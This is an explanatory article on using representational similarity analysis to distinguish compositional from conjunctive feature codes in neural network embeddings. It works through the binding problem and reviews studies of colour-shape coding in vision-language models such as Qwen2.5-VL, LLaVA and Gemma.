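# Using representational similarity analysis to tell compositional from conjunctive codes in neural network embeddings

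## The two codes and the idea of comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis is a method for studying how a brain or an artificial neural network represents a set of inputs. An analyst records the pattern of activity that each input evokes, measures how similar every pair of patterns is, and compares these similarities with those a hypothesis predicts. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain recordings, and researchers now use it on artificial networks too. It can help show how a network represents a red square. The network may have a part for "red" and a part for "square" and reuse both for other red things and other squares. Or it may treat the red square as a separate item, no more similar to a red circle than to a blue circle. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) asked which of these holds in three vision-language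 models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

An artificial network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer. The list that stands for an input, or for part of one, at a given layer is an embedding. It is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property that varies across the stimuli, such as colour, and red is one value of that feature. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, similarly describe experiments as a space with one dimension per feature, and warn that an analysis can mislead if it leaves out a relevant feature. A feature conjunction is a particular combination of feature values. The smallest useful example has two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (L and T), which give four conjunctions: red L, red T, blue L and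 blue T.

### The two codes

Write $f(c,s)$ for the embedding of an object with colour $c$ and shape $s$. A compositional code, in its pure form, is a sum of one vector per feature value:

$$f(c,s) = u_c + v_s$$

The vector $u_{red}$ is the same whether the object is an L or a T, and $v_L$ is the same whether the L is red or blue. A conjunctive code gives each conjunction a vector of its own:

$$f(c,s) = w_{cs}$$

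Here $w_{red,L}$ is no more related to $w_{red,T}$ than to $w_{blue,T}$. For example, in a network with four units, let $u_{red}$, $u_{blue}$, $v_L$ and $v_T$ switch on units 1 to 4, respectively. For the conjunctive code, let each conjunction switch on its own unit.

| Conjunction | Compositional code | In numbers | Conjunctive code | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red L | $u_{red} + v_L$ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | $w_{red,L}$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
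| red T | $u_{red} + v_T$ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | $w_{red,T}$ | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| blue L | $u_{blue} + v_L$ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | $w_{blue,L}$ | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| blue T | $u_{blue} + v_T$ | (0, 1, 0, 1) | $w_{blue,T}$ | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A simple measure of similarity is the cosine: multiply two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Under the compositional code, red L and red T have one active unit in common, so the products add up to 1. Each vector has length √2, and the similarity is therefore 1/2. The algebra shows where this comes from:

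$$(u_{red} + v_L)\cdot(u_{red} + v_T) = u_{red}\cdot u_{red} + u_{red}\cdot v_T + v_L\cdot u_{red} + v_L\cdot v_T$$

With the parts at right angles to each other, every term vanishes except the product of the shared colour vector with itself. Red L and blue T share nothing, so for them all four terms vanish. The full table, called a similarity matrix, looks like this for the compositional code:

| | red L | red T | blue L | blue T |
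|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red L** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **red T** | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **blue L** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **blue T** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The conjunctive code's similarity matrix has 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Its vectors for red L and red T are at right angles even though both objects are red.

The similarity of one half assumes that the colour and shape vectors have equal length. If the colour vectors were twice as long as the shape vectors, two objects of the same colour would have a similarity of 0.8 and two of the same shape only 0.2. But as long as the colour and shape vectors are at right angles, the similarity of a pair that shares one feature value always falls between that of a pair that shares none and that of a pair that shares both, and this intermediate level is the mark of a compositional code. Real codes can also mix compositional and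 conjunctive parts in any proportion. For example, the embedding $u_c + v_s + w_{cs}$ contains reusable parts for colour and shape and a part specific to their conjunction.

The distinction between compositional and conjunctive codes is older than those names. In neuroscience, *Feature-coding transitions to conjunction-coding with progression through human visual cortex* (Cowell, Leger and Serences, 2017) distinguishes feature-coding from conjunction-coding, in which the representation of an object differs from the sum of its feature parts. Using brain scans of people looking at sixteen objects built from four two-valued features, it reports that feature-coding dominated in early visual cortex and conjunction-coding in inferior temporal and posterior parietal cortex. Work on distributed representations, in which many units together represent one thing, uses other terms. *Distributed Representations*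 (Olah, 2023) revisits examples that Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Thorpe called a code with one neuron for each colour-shape pair "local", and one with separate neurons for colours and for shapes "semi-local".

A conjunctive code does not need one neuron per conjunction, though those names may suggest it. Olah discusses a dense code that represents every coloured shape with only four neurons, as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. He classes it with the local code because its basic items are also whole colour-shape combinations. Likewise, a compositional code can spread "red" over many units. The codes differ in how their vectors relate to one another, and it is easy to miss this in a list of what each neuron responds to.

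### What reuse gains and what it costs

The compositional vectors obey a simple identity. Changing L to T adds the same difference, $v_T - v_L$, to a red letter as to a blue one, so

$$f(blue,T) = f(blue,L) + f(red,T) - f(red,L)$$

In the numbers above, (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose a later stage of the network learns a linear readout of shape, a weighted sum of the units that should give −1 for L and +1 for T, and trains on every conjunction except blue T. If its outputs for those three are correct, the identity fixes its output for blue T at −1 + 1 − (−1) = +1. The readout therefore classifies blue T correctly without having trained on it, which is how reusable parts support generalisation to new combinations. Under the conjunctive code, the same training leaves the weight on the blue T unit at its initial value, so the readout has no basis for classifying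 blue T.

The same identity causes trouble as soon as there are two objects. Rearranged, it reads

$$f(red,L) + f(blue,T) = f(red,T) + f(blue,L)$$

If a network represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects, the compositional code gives (1, 1, 1, 1) both for a red L beside a blue T and for a red T beside a blue L. The conjunctive code gives the two scenes different vectors, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

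This is an instance of the binding problem, which is how to represent which features belong to which object when several objects are present. A sum of features is unambiguous for one object because it contains only one colour and one shape. With two objects, the sum contains two colours and two shapes but doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the example that the features red, green, apple and pear fit a red apple with a green pear just as well as a green apple with a red pear. They trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and neuroscientists have debated it since the 1970s. According to *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015), designers of pattern-recognition benchmarks have mostly set up their tasks to avoid it.

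*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the missing information precisely. Its feature code lists which feature values are present anywhere in a scene, and its object code lists which objects are present. The object code determines the feature code, but the feature code does not determine the object code. With two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (L and T), there are fifteen possible non-empty sets of distinct objects, and seven of them contain all four feature values. Knowing only that all four values are present therefore leaves about 2.8 bits of uncertainty if the seven sets are equally likely. Adding feature vectors preserves somewhat more information than listing features, because the sum also reflects how often each value occurs, but it still cannot distinguish a red L and a blue T from a blue L and a red T.

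Networks can avoid this problem in several ways. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys several, such as multiplying each item's vector by a different matrix before adding, so that the sum preserves the roles. A network can also keep the vectors separate instead of adding them. A Vision Transformer, for example, cuts an image into patches and keeps an embedding for each. Huang and colleagues found that the full set of patch embeddings held almost all the information about which objects were present, while the single embedding that summarises the image held less than half.

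So the information may well survive somewhere in the network, but it is harder to use. A network that searches a crowded image for a red L with compositional vectors finds a partial match, 1/2 in the example, at every red T and every blue L, whereas a conjunctive code would give those distractors a match of 0. This interference should grow with the number of shared features, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that pattern as a diagnostic for systems that process several items at once. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, which are groups of three objects in which one shares its colour with the second and its shape with the third, such as a green triangle with a green X and a yellow triangle. Huang and colleagues report that a vision-language model's accuracy in describing a scene fell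 steadily as the number of triplets increased.

Errors of this kind are expected if a model's embeddings are compositional. But they are only indirect evidence, because a model could confuse similar objects for other reasons, such as an imprecise record of where each object is. Determining which code a network uses requires examining its embeddings.

### Comparing similarities

A linear probe, a small readout trained to recover a feature value from the embedding, succeeds under both codes when it is trained and tested on all four conjunctions. As Olah points out, recovering "red" therefore does not show that the network has a part for red. In the conjunctive code, a probe with weight 1 on the two units for red L and red T detects red perfectly, although that code has no vector for red. In the compositional code, a weight on the single red unit does the same job. The codes differ in the distances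 among the four points, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call the geometry of a representation. They likewise observe that, in brain data, two classes of stimuli can be distinguishable under many different geometries.

Representational similarity analysis compares representations by their geometry. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), drawing on a long tradition of similarity analysis in psychology. They wanted to test computational models against brain activity. A brain scan gives a value for each voxel, a small cube of tissue, and a model gives a value for each of its units, but nobody knows which unit corresponds to which voxel, and their numbers may differ.

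Their solution has two steps. The analyst first compares the stimuli with each other within each system, producing one matrix for the brain data and another for the model. Both matrices have one row and one column per stimulus, however many voxels or units each system has. The analyst then compares the matrices, usually by correlating their corresponding entries. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, count statistical inference about the competing models as a third step. Neuroscientists mostly work with dissimilarities, such as 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns. Converting both matrices from similarities to dissimilarities this way doesn't change the correlation between them.

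The similarity between two vectors depends only on how they lie relative to each other, not on what individual units respond to. If the colour vectors of the example are replaced with $u_{red}$ = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and $u_{blue}$ = (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), no unit responds to red alone, and anyone inspecting units one by one would describe a different network. But the colour vectors still have length 1, up to rounding, and are still at right angles, so the similarity matrix does not change. The same property lets researchers compare very different kinds of measurements. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects to relate electrical recordings from the scalp, brain scans and the layers of an artificial network. Each source gave a matrix with the same 276 pairs of objects.

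To tell a compositional code from a conjunctive one, the analyst compares the network's observed similarity matrix with two templates. A template is the idealised similarity matrix that a hypothesis about the code predicts. In the two-by-two example, the compositional template is the table of ones, halves and zeros above, and the conjunctive template has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network's compositional score is the correlation of its observed similarity matrix with the compositional template, and its conjunctive score is the correlation with the conjunctive template. A score of 1 requires the observed similarities to rise and fall exactly in step with the predicted ones, but the values may differ. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 correlate perfectly with template values of 1, 1/2 and 0.

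## A published analysis of three vision-language models

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied why vision-language models make binding errors, such as reporting a blue circle in an image that contains a blue square and a red circle. Most of their May 2026 paper concerns a possible remedy, which is to train a model to write down each object's coordinates before it answers. They suspected that binding errors come from overlap between compositional embeddings, so the paper begins with a much shorter similarity analysis to check whether the embeddings are compositional.

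The researchers first analyzed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then repeated the analysis on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. All three are open models, so researchers can run them on their own machines and record the embeddings at every layer.

### From images to scores

The stimuli were coloured letters. Four colours (red, green, blue and purple) and four shapes (L, T, H and E) give 16 conjunctions. Each image contained a single letter, and for each conjunction the researchers made 81 images by placing the letter in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid. That makes 1,296 images in total. For each model, they then proceeded as follows:

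1. They passed the images through the model one at a time and, at each layer, took the embedding of the patch that contained the letter.
2. They averaged the 81 embeddings of each conjunction, which left 16 vectors per layer.
3. They correlated every pair of these vectors, which gave a 16-by-16 similarity matrix for each layer.
4. They averaged these matrices across layers.
5. They correlated the averaged matrix with a compositional template and with a conjunctive template.

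The averaging in step 2 makes the vectors depend less on the letter's position. The correlation in step 3 is the cosine between two vectors after subtracting from each the mean of its entries.

Sixteen conjunctions form 120 different pairs. Of these, 24 pairs share a colour, 24 share a shape and 72 share neither. The two codes predict different similarities only for the 48 pairs that share one feature value, so the comparison between the templates depends on those. The scores were:

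| Model | Compositional score | Conjunctive score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9269 | 0.6278 | 0.2991 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.8283 | 0.5634 | 0.2649 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.6203 | 0.4615 | 0.1588 |

The compositional score is higher than the conjunctive score in all three models. The researchers attribute this in Qwen to the intermediate similarity of pairs that share one feature value. Going by the squared scores, the compositional template accounts for about 86% of the variation among Qwen's similarities but only about 38% among Gemma's. The two templates resemble each other, so even a purely compositional code would have a conjunctive score well above zero, and Qwen's conjunctive score of 0.63 does not mean that its code is 63% conjunctive.

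Averaging across layers in step 4 can also make a network look more compositional than any of its layers. In the two-by-two example of red and blue Ls and Ts, suppose that one layer represents mostly colour, so that pairs with the same colour have a similarity of 0.9 and pairs with the same shape 0.1. Another layer represents mostly shape and has these values reversed. In both layers, pairs that share nothing have a similarity of 0. The average of the two matrices has 0.5 for every pair that shares one feature value, which matches the compositional template perfectly. Each layer alone has a compositional score of only 0.78.

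Haputhanthri and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each layer and report that the compositional score stayed above the conjunctive score in every layer of all three models, so the result does not come from a few unusual layers. This finding doesn't rule out the scenario above, however, because both layers in that example also have a higher compositional score (0.78) than conjunctive score (0.64). The size of the compositional score at each layer and the separate similarities for same-colour and same-shape pairs would help, but the text gives neither.

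### Details missing from the text

Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores has to guess at several choices. Haputhanthri and colleagues show the two templates as pictures but don't give the numerical values in the text or captions. An obvious guess for the compositional template is 1, 1/2 and 0. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, wrote out this template for an earlier model, Qwen2-VL. They made one matrix with a 1 wherever two objects had the same colour, made another for shape, and averaged the two. All three also co-wrote the May 2026 paper, so the later template may well be the same.

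The researchers also don't state in the text which matrix entries they correlated with the templates. If the conjunctive template is 0 everywhere off the diagonal, a correlation with it is undefined without the diagonal, so the reported conjunctive scores suggest that they included it. They don't name the type of correlation either. Assouel and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the numbers, could give different scores.

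The scores are given to four decimal places, but without confidence intervals, standard errors or significance tests. There is also no noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score a correct template could reach given the variability of the data. Without one, Gemma's score of 0.6203 is hard to interpret. Gemma's code may depart systematically from the compositional template, or its averaged embeddings may just be less stable.

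The paper also doesn't specify whether the embeddings from "each layer" came from the vision encoder, the language model or both. The vision encoder processes the image, and the language model processes the resulting image embeddings together with the text. If the layers include those of the language model, the text prompt may matter too, and the paper doesn't give one for the single-letter images. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar analysis with one prompt template for colour and another for shape. Embeddings of objects with the same colour were closer together when the prompt asked about colour than when it asked about shape.

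### Attention in crowded scenes

The second experiment used visual search, a task psychologists have long given to people. The model receives an image of many coloured letters and has to determine whether a target, such as a green T, is among them. Haputhanthri and colleagues built images with 50 objects each: one target and three groups of 16 or 17 distractors, one group sharing the target's colour, one sharing its shape, and one sharing neither. They made roughly 50 to 60 images, covering 10 to 12 colour-shape combinations, and measured how Qwen2.5-VL distributed its attention.

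Attention lets one position in a transformer network draw information from other positions. The network computes a match score for each available position and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers averaged these weights over the objects in each group and then over images. Qwen's attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. The three groups of distractors were almost equal in size, so group size can't explain the difference. The researchers ran this test only on Qwen, and they don't specify which layers or attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention within a layer) they included in the average.

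A small calculation shows why one might expect this from a compositional code. Suppose that the weight on each object is proportional to $e^{4s}$, where $s$ is the similarity between the object and the target. Under the compositional code, $s$ is 1 for the target, 1/2 for a distractor that shares one feature value and 0 for the rest. With 33 distractors that share a feature value and 16 that share none, the weights are

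$$\text{target: } \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 33e^2 + 16} \approx 0.17, \qquad \text{33 partial matches together: } \frac{33e^2}{e^4 + 33e^2 + 16} \approx 0.78$$

Each partial match gets much less attention than the target, but together they get more than four times as much, which is what Haputhanthri and colleagues mean by interference. Under a conjunctive code, all 49 distractors have a similarity of 0, and the target's share rises to 53%.

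The factor of 4 in the exponent is arbitrary, and the outcome depends heavily on it. With a factor of 10, the target gets 82% of the attention even under the compositional code. So overlap between embeddings makes interference possible, but the amount of interference depends on how sharply the network separates good matches from partial ones. A real network also transforms its embeddings before computing match scores, which can increase or reduce the overlap.

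### From overlap to binding errors

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that binding errors "arise due to attentional interference between compositional representations". The reasoning follows a theory of human cognition that Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen put forward in 2021. On this theory, the reusable parts that support generalisation also cause the binding problem. Webb and Cohen are also authors of the May 2026 paper. Applied to a vision-language model, the argument has four steps:

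- Embeddings of objects that share a feature value overlap.
- They still overlap when many objects are present.
- This overlap draws attention to distractors that resemble the target.
- The misdirected attention causes wrong answers.

The similarity analysis supports the first step in three models, but it doesn't directly test the second, because each image it used contained only one letter. The layers of these networks mix information between patches, so the embedding of a red L could change when a red T is next to it. For the third step, the researchers measured where attention went in one model but inferred the cause. A prompt for a green T contains the words "green" and "T", and separate matches to each word could produce the same attention pattern regardless of how much the embeddings of whole objects overlap. The fourth step is also an inference, because this part of the paper doesn't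 report whether Qwen was wrong more often on the images where the distractors drew more attention.

Attention to distractors that resemble the target may not be a fault. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) reviews Guided Search, a theory of human vision which holds that people use simple features, above all colour, to steer attention towards likely targets. Someone looking for a green T among 50 letters does well to ignore everything that isn't green, which leaves 17 or 18 candidates in the scenes described above. So even an efficient searcher would look mostly at objects that share a feature with the target. This attention counts as interference only if it makes the answer worse.

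The errors may also be avoidable even when embeddings overlap. Huang and colleagues recovered almost all the information about which objects are present from the patch embeddings, using only a simplified attention mechanism trained for the purpose. If overlap does cause the errors, the problem probably lies as much in how the model reads its embeddings as in the embeddings themselves. The May 2026 paper's fine-tuning experiments, in which models learned to point to objects one by one, are consistent with this, though they change much more than attention.

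### Related evidence

Three months earlier, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) published the closest thing to a replication, *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and a third model, InternVL2.5-8B, using six colours and six shapes, again with one object per image and 81 positions per conjunction. They averaged the embeddings of each conjunction, subtracted the overall average and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the 36 resulting vectors. Objects that shared a colour or a shape were more similar than objects that shared neither, and in Gemma the similarities of the three groups did not overlap.

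That result makes Gemma's code look more clearly compositional than its score of 0.6203 does. However, the two studies processed the embeddings differently. Savietto and colleagues analysed only the output of the vision component and removed what all objects have in common, while Haputhanthri and colleagues averaged matrices over many layers. Gemma's lower score may reflect these choices at least as much as its code. The earlier study is evidence against a purely conjunctive code, but it did not compare its matrices with a conjunctive template, so it does not show how much of the code is specific to conjunctions. It is also not an independent check, because Declan Campbell and Jonathan Cohen worked on both studies.

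Savietto and colleagues measured the relation between similarity and wrong answers, which the May 2026 paper left out. They asked the models whether a given coloured shape was present in scenes with up to 40 distractors. For each scene, they found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's, grouped the trials by this similarity and calculated the accuracy of each group. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations across the three models from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. A wrong answer meant overlooking the target in the first case and reporting one that wasn't there in the second.

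This is partial evidence linking overlap to errors. But the correlations are across groups of trials, which vary much less than single trials, and similarity in these scenes is strongly associated with whether any distractor shares a feature with the target. Any explanation in which shared features cause errors would predict roughly the same decline.

Assouel and colleagues offer one such explanation. In their study, Qwen2-VL had to complete a caption by naming the one object missing from it. They found that the network tracks objects with position IDs, vectors that mark where an object is and not what it looks like. When the objects in a scene shared features, the position IDs were weaker and the model made more mistakes. With nine objects, its accuracy was 0.99 when every object had its own colour and shape and 0.89 when objects shared them. The researchers then replaced the model's internal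 state at one layer with the average state for the same target position in scenes without shared features. This raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94 with nine objects and from 0.59 to 0.70 with 16.

Assouel and colleagues changed the network and observed the effect on its answers, so their experiment is stronger evidence about the cause of errors than a pattern of similarities or attention. The result is also compatible with Haputhanthri and colleagues' account. Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the position IDs, and overlap between compositional embeddings is a plausible explanation. But the weak position IDs could have some other source, in which case the compositional code and the binding errors would occur together without one causing the other.

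As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the same comparison of compositional and conjunctive scores for newer models. The three models in the May 2026 study date from 2025 or earlier and have at most about 12 billion parameters, so larger and more recent models may or may not show the same pattern.

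## Choosing the stimuli, the embeddings and the similarity measure

A similarity matrix can look compositional because the network's code is compositional or because of the analyst's choice of images, vectors and similarity measure. The analyst makes these choices before comparing the matrix with a template, and a high correlation can't make up for a bad choice.

### Crossing the features

In a crossed design, every value of one feature appears with every value of the other, as in the four colours and four shapes of Haputhanthri and colleagues. With a complete set, the analyst can check whether a change of shape has the same effect in every colour. For two colours and two shapes, the check is

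$$d = f(red,L) - f(red,T) - f(blue,L) + f(blue,T)$$

The vector $d$ is the difference between the two sides of the identity that compositional vectors obey, so it is zero under a compositional code. Under the conjunctive code with one unit per conjunction, $d$ is (1, −1, −1, 1).

This formula uses all four conjunctions, so it can't be checked without blue T. Call the other three embeddings $a$ (red L), $b$ (red T) and $c$ (blue L). Setting $u_{red} = 0$, $v_L = a$, $v_T = b$ and $u_{blue} = c - a$ reproduces all three exactly as sums of parts, even if they came from a conjunctive code. Any three vectors can be fitted this way, so these three embeddings can't rule out a sum of parts. In a design with four colours and four shapes, a sum of parts has seven free vectors rather than eight, because adding a vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves the sums unchanged.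 The 16 conjunctions therefore leave nine independent checks like $d$, and each missing conjunction usually removes one.

The worst case is a set in which each colour has its own shape, such as red L, green T, blue H and purple E. No two of these objects share a feature value, so the two codes have identical templates, with a similarity of 0 for every pair. Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on visual search with six target conjunctions of this kind and kept other combinations for testing. This is a sensible way to test generalisation, but a similarity analysis of those six objects alone could not distinguish the two codes.

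Crossing also works with more features. In *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical brain activity from 16 people as they viewed striped patterns that varied in orientation, stripe spacing, colour and contrast. Each feature had four values, which gave 256 images. The researchers looked for conjunctions by comparing groups of images with the same feature values in different combinations. For example, one group contained orientation 1 with colour 1 and orientation 3 with colour 4, and the other swapped the colours. Neither orientation nor colour alone distinguishes these groups, so a classifier that separates them must use the combination of orientation and colour. The researchers found reliable conjunction signals for four of the six pairs of features, starting at least 8 milliseconds after the signals for the individual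 features.

### Properties that follow a feature

A crossed design doesn't protect against a third property that varies with one of the features. Suppose all the red letters are large and all the blue ones small, and a network represents size and shape but not colour. Red L and red T then share the vector for "large", and the similarities are 1, 1/2 and 0, exactly as for a compositional code of colour and shape. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the network has a reusable part for red.

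If the third property depends on the conjunction, the opposite error occurs. Suppose that each conjunction always appears in its own position, and that the network adds a position vector of the same length as its colour and shape vectors. Objects that share one feature value then share one vector out of three instead of one out of two. Their similarity drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and a network that only adds colour, shape and position vectors looks partly conjunctive. Haputhanthri and colleagues avoided this by showing every conjunction at the same 81 positions.

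Some resemblances are harder to remove. For example, an L fits inside an E, but a T does not. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that similar inputs tend to get similar representations in the first few layers, even in networks with random weights. It therefore helps to compute the same similarity matrix for the raw pixels and for an untrained copy of the network. Any pattern in these matrices comes from the images or the architecture rather than from training.

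When the stimuli are words, frequency is the main property to check. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed the word embeddings of two language models through training and found that words with similar frequency ranks moved closer together. In a set of words that crosses living and non-living with large and small, the words for living things may cluster because of their frequency if most of them are common and most of the others are rare.

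### Which embedding to analyse

A vision-language model has many vectors that might represent the same letter. The most direct choice is the embedding of the patch that contains the letter. If the letter covers several patches, averaging their embeddings is safer, because a patch with only a corner of the letter may show its colour but not its shape.

Averaging the embeddings of all the patches in an image can let the background dominate the similarity. Suppose an image has 256 patches, the object covers 16 of them, and the object and background embeddings are equally long and at right angles. The average is then 1/16 object and 15/16 background, so the background contributes 225 times as much as the object to the dot product of two identical images. Two images with the same background therefore have a cosine of 225/226, or 0.996, even if their object embeddings are at right angles to each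 other. The effect is smaller in real networks because background patches pick up information about the object.

Some models also compute a single summary vector in a more selective way. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) applied similarity analysis to such vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The images showed colour words in coloured ink, the words in grey, or the colours without words. The study's question was whether the word or the ink matters more to the image as a whole, and a summary vector suits that question. It is less suitable for questions about one object among several, because it mixes them all.

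In text, word order limits which embeddings can show a conjunctive code. Most language models process text from left to right, so in "red square" they compute the embedding of "red" without access to "square". Only the embedding of "square" or of a later word can be specific to the conjunction. An analysis of the embedding of "red" would find no conjunctive part, even if the model encoded the conjunction at a later word.

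The choice of layer also matters, because early layers follow the input more closely and later ones may emphasize what the task requires. Averaging similarity matrices over layers can hide this difference, so it is better to report results for each layer. If the analysis needs a single layer, the analyst should choose it before seeing the scores.

### What averaging and single objects hide

Averaging over the same positions for every conjunction keeps position from distinguishing them, but it can also remove a conjunctive part. Suppose that the network adds a vector specific to the conjunction and to the place, such as "red L in the top left corner", and that these vectors are as long as the colour and shape vectors but unrelated from one position to the next. At any single position, objects that share one feature value have a similarity of 1/3, so the code is clearly not purely compositional.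 The average of 81 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 1/9, however, and a squared length of 1/81. After averaging, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{2 + 1/81} \approx 0.497$$

which is almost exactly the 1/2 of a pure compositional code. The averaged analysis would miss precisely the kind of code that could tie features to objects by their location. A remedy is to compute a similarity matrix at each position as well and see whether it agrees with the averaged one.

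Images of single objects are not enough to show how a network binds the features of several objects. Suppose two networks use the same compositional code for each object, but one adds the object vectors together and the other keeps them separate. Their similarity matrices for single objects are identical, but only the network that adds the vectors loses the information about which colour goes with which shape.

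An analyst interested in binding therefore needs scenes with several objects. The analyst can adapt the matched groups of Grootswagers and colleagues by comparing scenes containing a red L and a blue T with scenes containing a red T and a blue L. Each object should appear equally often on the left and on the right, since otherwise a network that records only which shape is on the left could distinguish the two kinds of scene. With that precaution, a consistent difference between the average embeddings of the two kinds of scene must reflect how the features combine.

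### The wording of the prompt

The embedding of an object in a vision-language model can also depend on the text. In August 2026, Song, Lepori and Pavlick tested this in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They made one image of a single object for each of the 36 conjunctions of six colours and six shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processed every image twice, once after the question "What is the shape of this object?" and once after the same question about colour. At each layer, they averaged the embeddings of the patches that the object covered and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of objects. They then correlated these similarities with a shape template, which is 1 for pairs with the same shape and 0 for other pairs, and with a colour template built the same way.

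The shape template fitted better than the colour template under both questions. But when the question was about colour, the shape template's fit fell and the colour template's rose. The paper plots the correlations as curves and gives no values in the text, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. Each conjunction had only one image, so chance differences in position could affect either fit. But they could hardly explain the shift, because the images were the same under both questions.

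A lower correlation with the shape template doesn't necessarily mean that the model represented shape more weakly. Suppose that objects of the same shape have a similarity of 0.6, objects of the same colour 0.2 and all other pairs 0. Excluding self-comparisons, the 36 objects form 630 pairs, and the correlation with the shape template is 0.94. If the similarity of same-colour objects rises to 0.4 and the other similarities stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.80 because there is more variation that shape doesn't explain.

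The researchers have better evidence that the representation of shape itself changed. For scenes with several objects, they estimated a direction in the embedding space for each shape and each colour, then measured how far each object's embedding extended along the directions for its own features. The shape component was larger when the prompt asked the model to focus on shape, and the colour component was larger when it asked about colour, though the effect was stronger for shape. In the single-object images, the embeddings of objects with different shapes were mostly less similar in layers 16, 19 and 22 when the question was about shape. The effect for colour was weaker and appeared by layers 25 and 28.

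A description of Qwen2.5-VL's similarity matrix is incomplete without the prompt, because similarities between the same images could reflect colour and shape more evenly under one wording than under another. The prompt's position also matters. In a model that processes its input from left to right, text can change an image's embeddings only if it comes before the image. Placing the prompt after the image therefore keeps the image embeddings the same whatever the question, which is convenient for studying how the model represents objects by default.

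The wording can matter even then, because it affects how the model uses those embeddings. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* reports that the answers of an earlier model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to questions about coloured words changed substantially with the phrasing of the question. We can't tell from those answers where in the network the change occurred.

### Four measures of similarity

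Once the analyst has one vector per conjunction, the remaining choice is how to compare them. In the formulas below, $x$ and $y$ are two embeddings, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of their entries.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | $x \cdot y$ | Neither length nor a shift of all embeddings |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$ | The length of each vector |
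| Pearson correlation | $\dfrac{(x-\bar{x}) \cdot (y-\bar{y})}{\lVert x-\bar{x} \rVert \, \lVert y-\bar{y} \rVert}$ | The average of each vector's entries, and the length that remains |
| Squared Euclidean distance | $\lVert x - y \rVert^2$ | Any vector added to all embeddings |

The squared Euclidean distance is a measure of dissimilarity, so it is 0 for identical vectors and grows as they move apart. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) explains its main advantage, which is that it adds up over dimensions at right angles. This makes the contribution of each feature easy to identify. If the colour vectors have length 2, the shape vectors have length 1 and all of them are at right angles, a change of colour contributes 8 and a change of shape contributes 2, so objects that differ in both are 10 apart.

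Cosine and Pearson correlation ignore the length of the embedding vectors, which is useful if length reflects something irrelevant, such as overall brightness. However, van den Bosch and colleagues warn that this can make weak responses look distinct. Two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near 0, so they appear very different, even though no classifier could tell which stimulus produced which. The same can happen at a network layer where the objects barely affect the embeddings.

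Pearson correlation also depends on which units carry the information. Rotating the whole space leaves the other three measures unchanged but can change Pearson correlation, because the average of a vector's entries depends on the units. Take the compositional code with four units, in which red L is (1, 0, 1, 0). Two objects of the same colour, or of the same shape, have a Pearson correlation of 0. If the colour vectors become (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), all the cosines stay the same, but the Pearson correlation becomes −0.84 between red L and red T and 0.41 between red L and blue L. With thousands of units the effect is usually far smaller, because subtracting the average removes only one dimension out of thousands.

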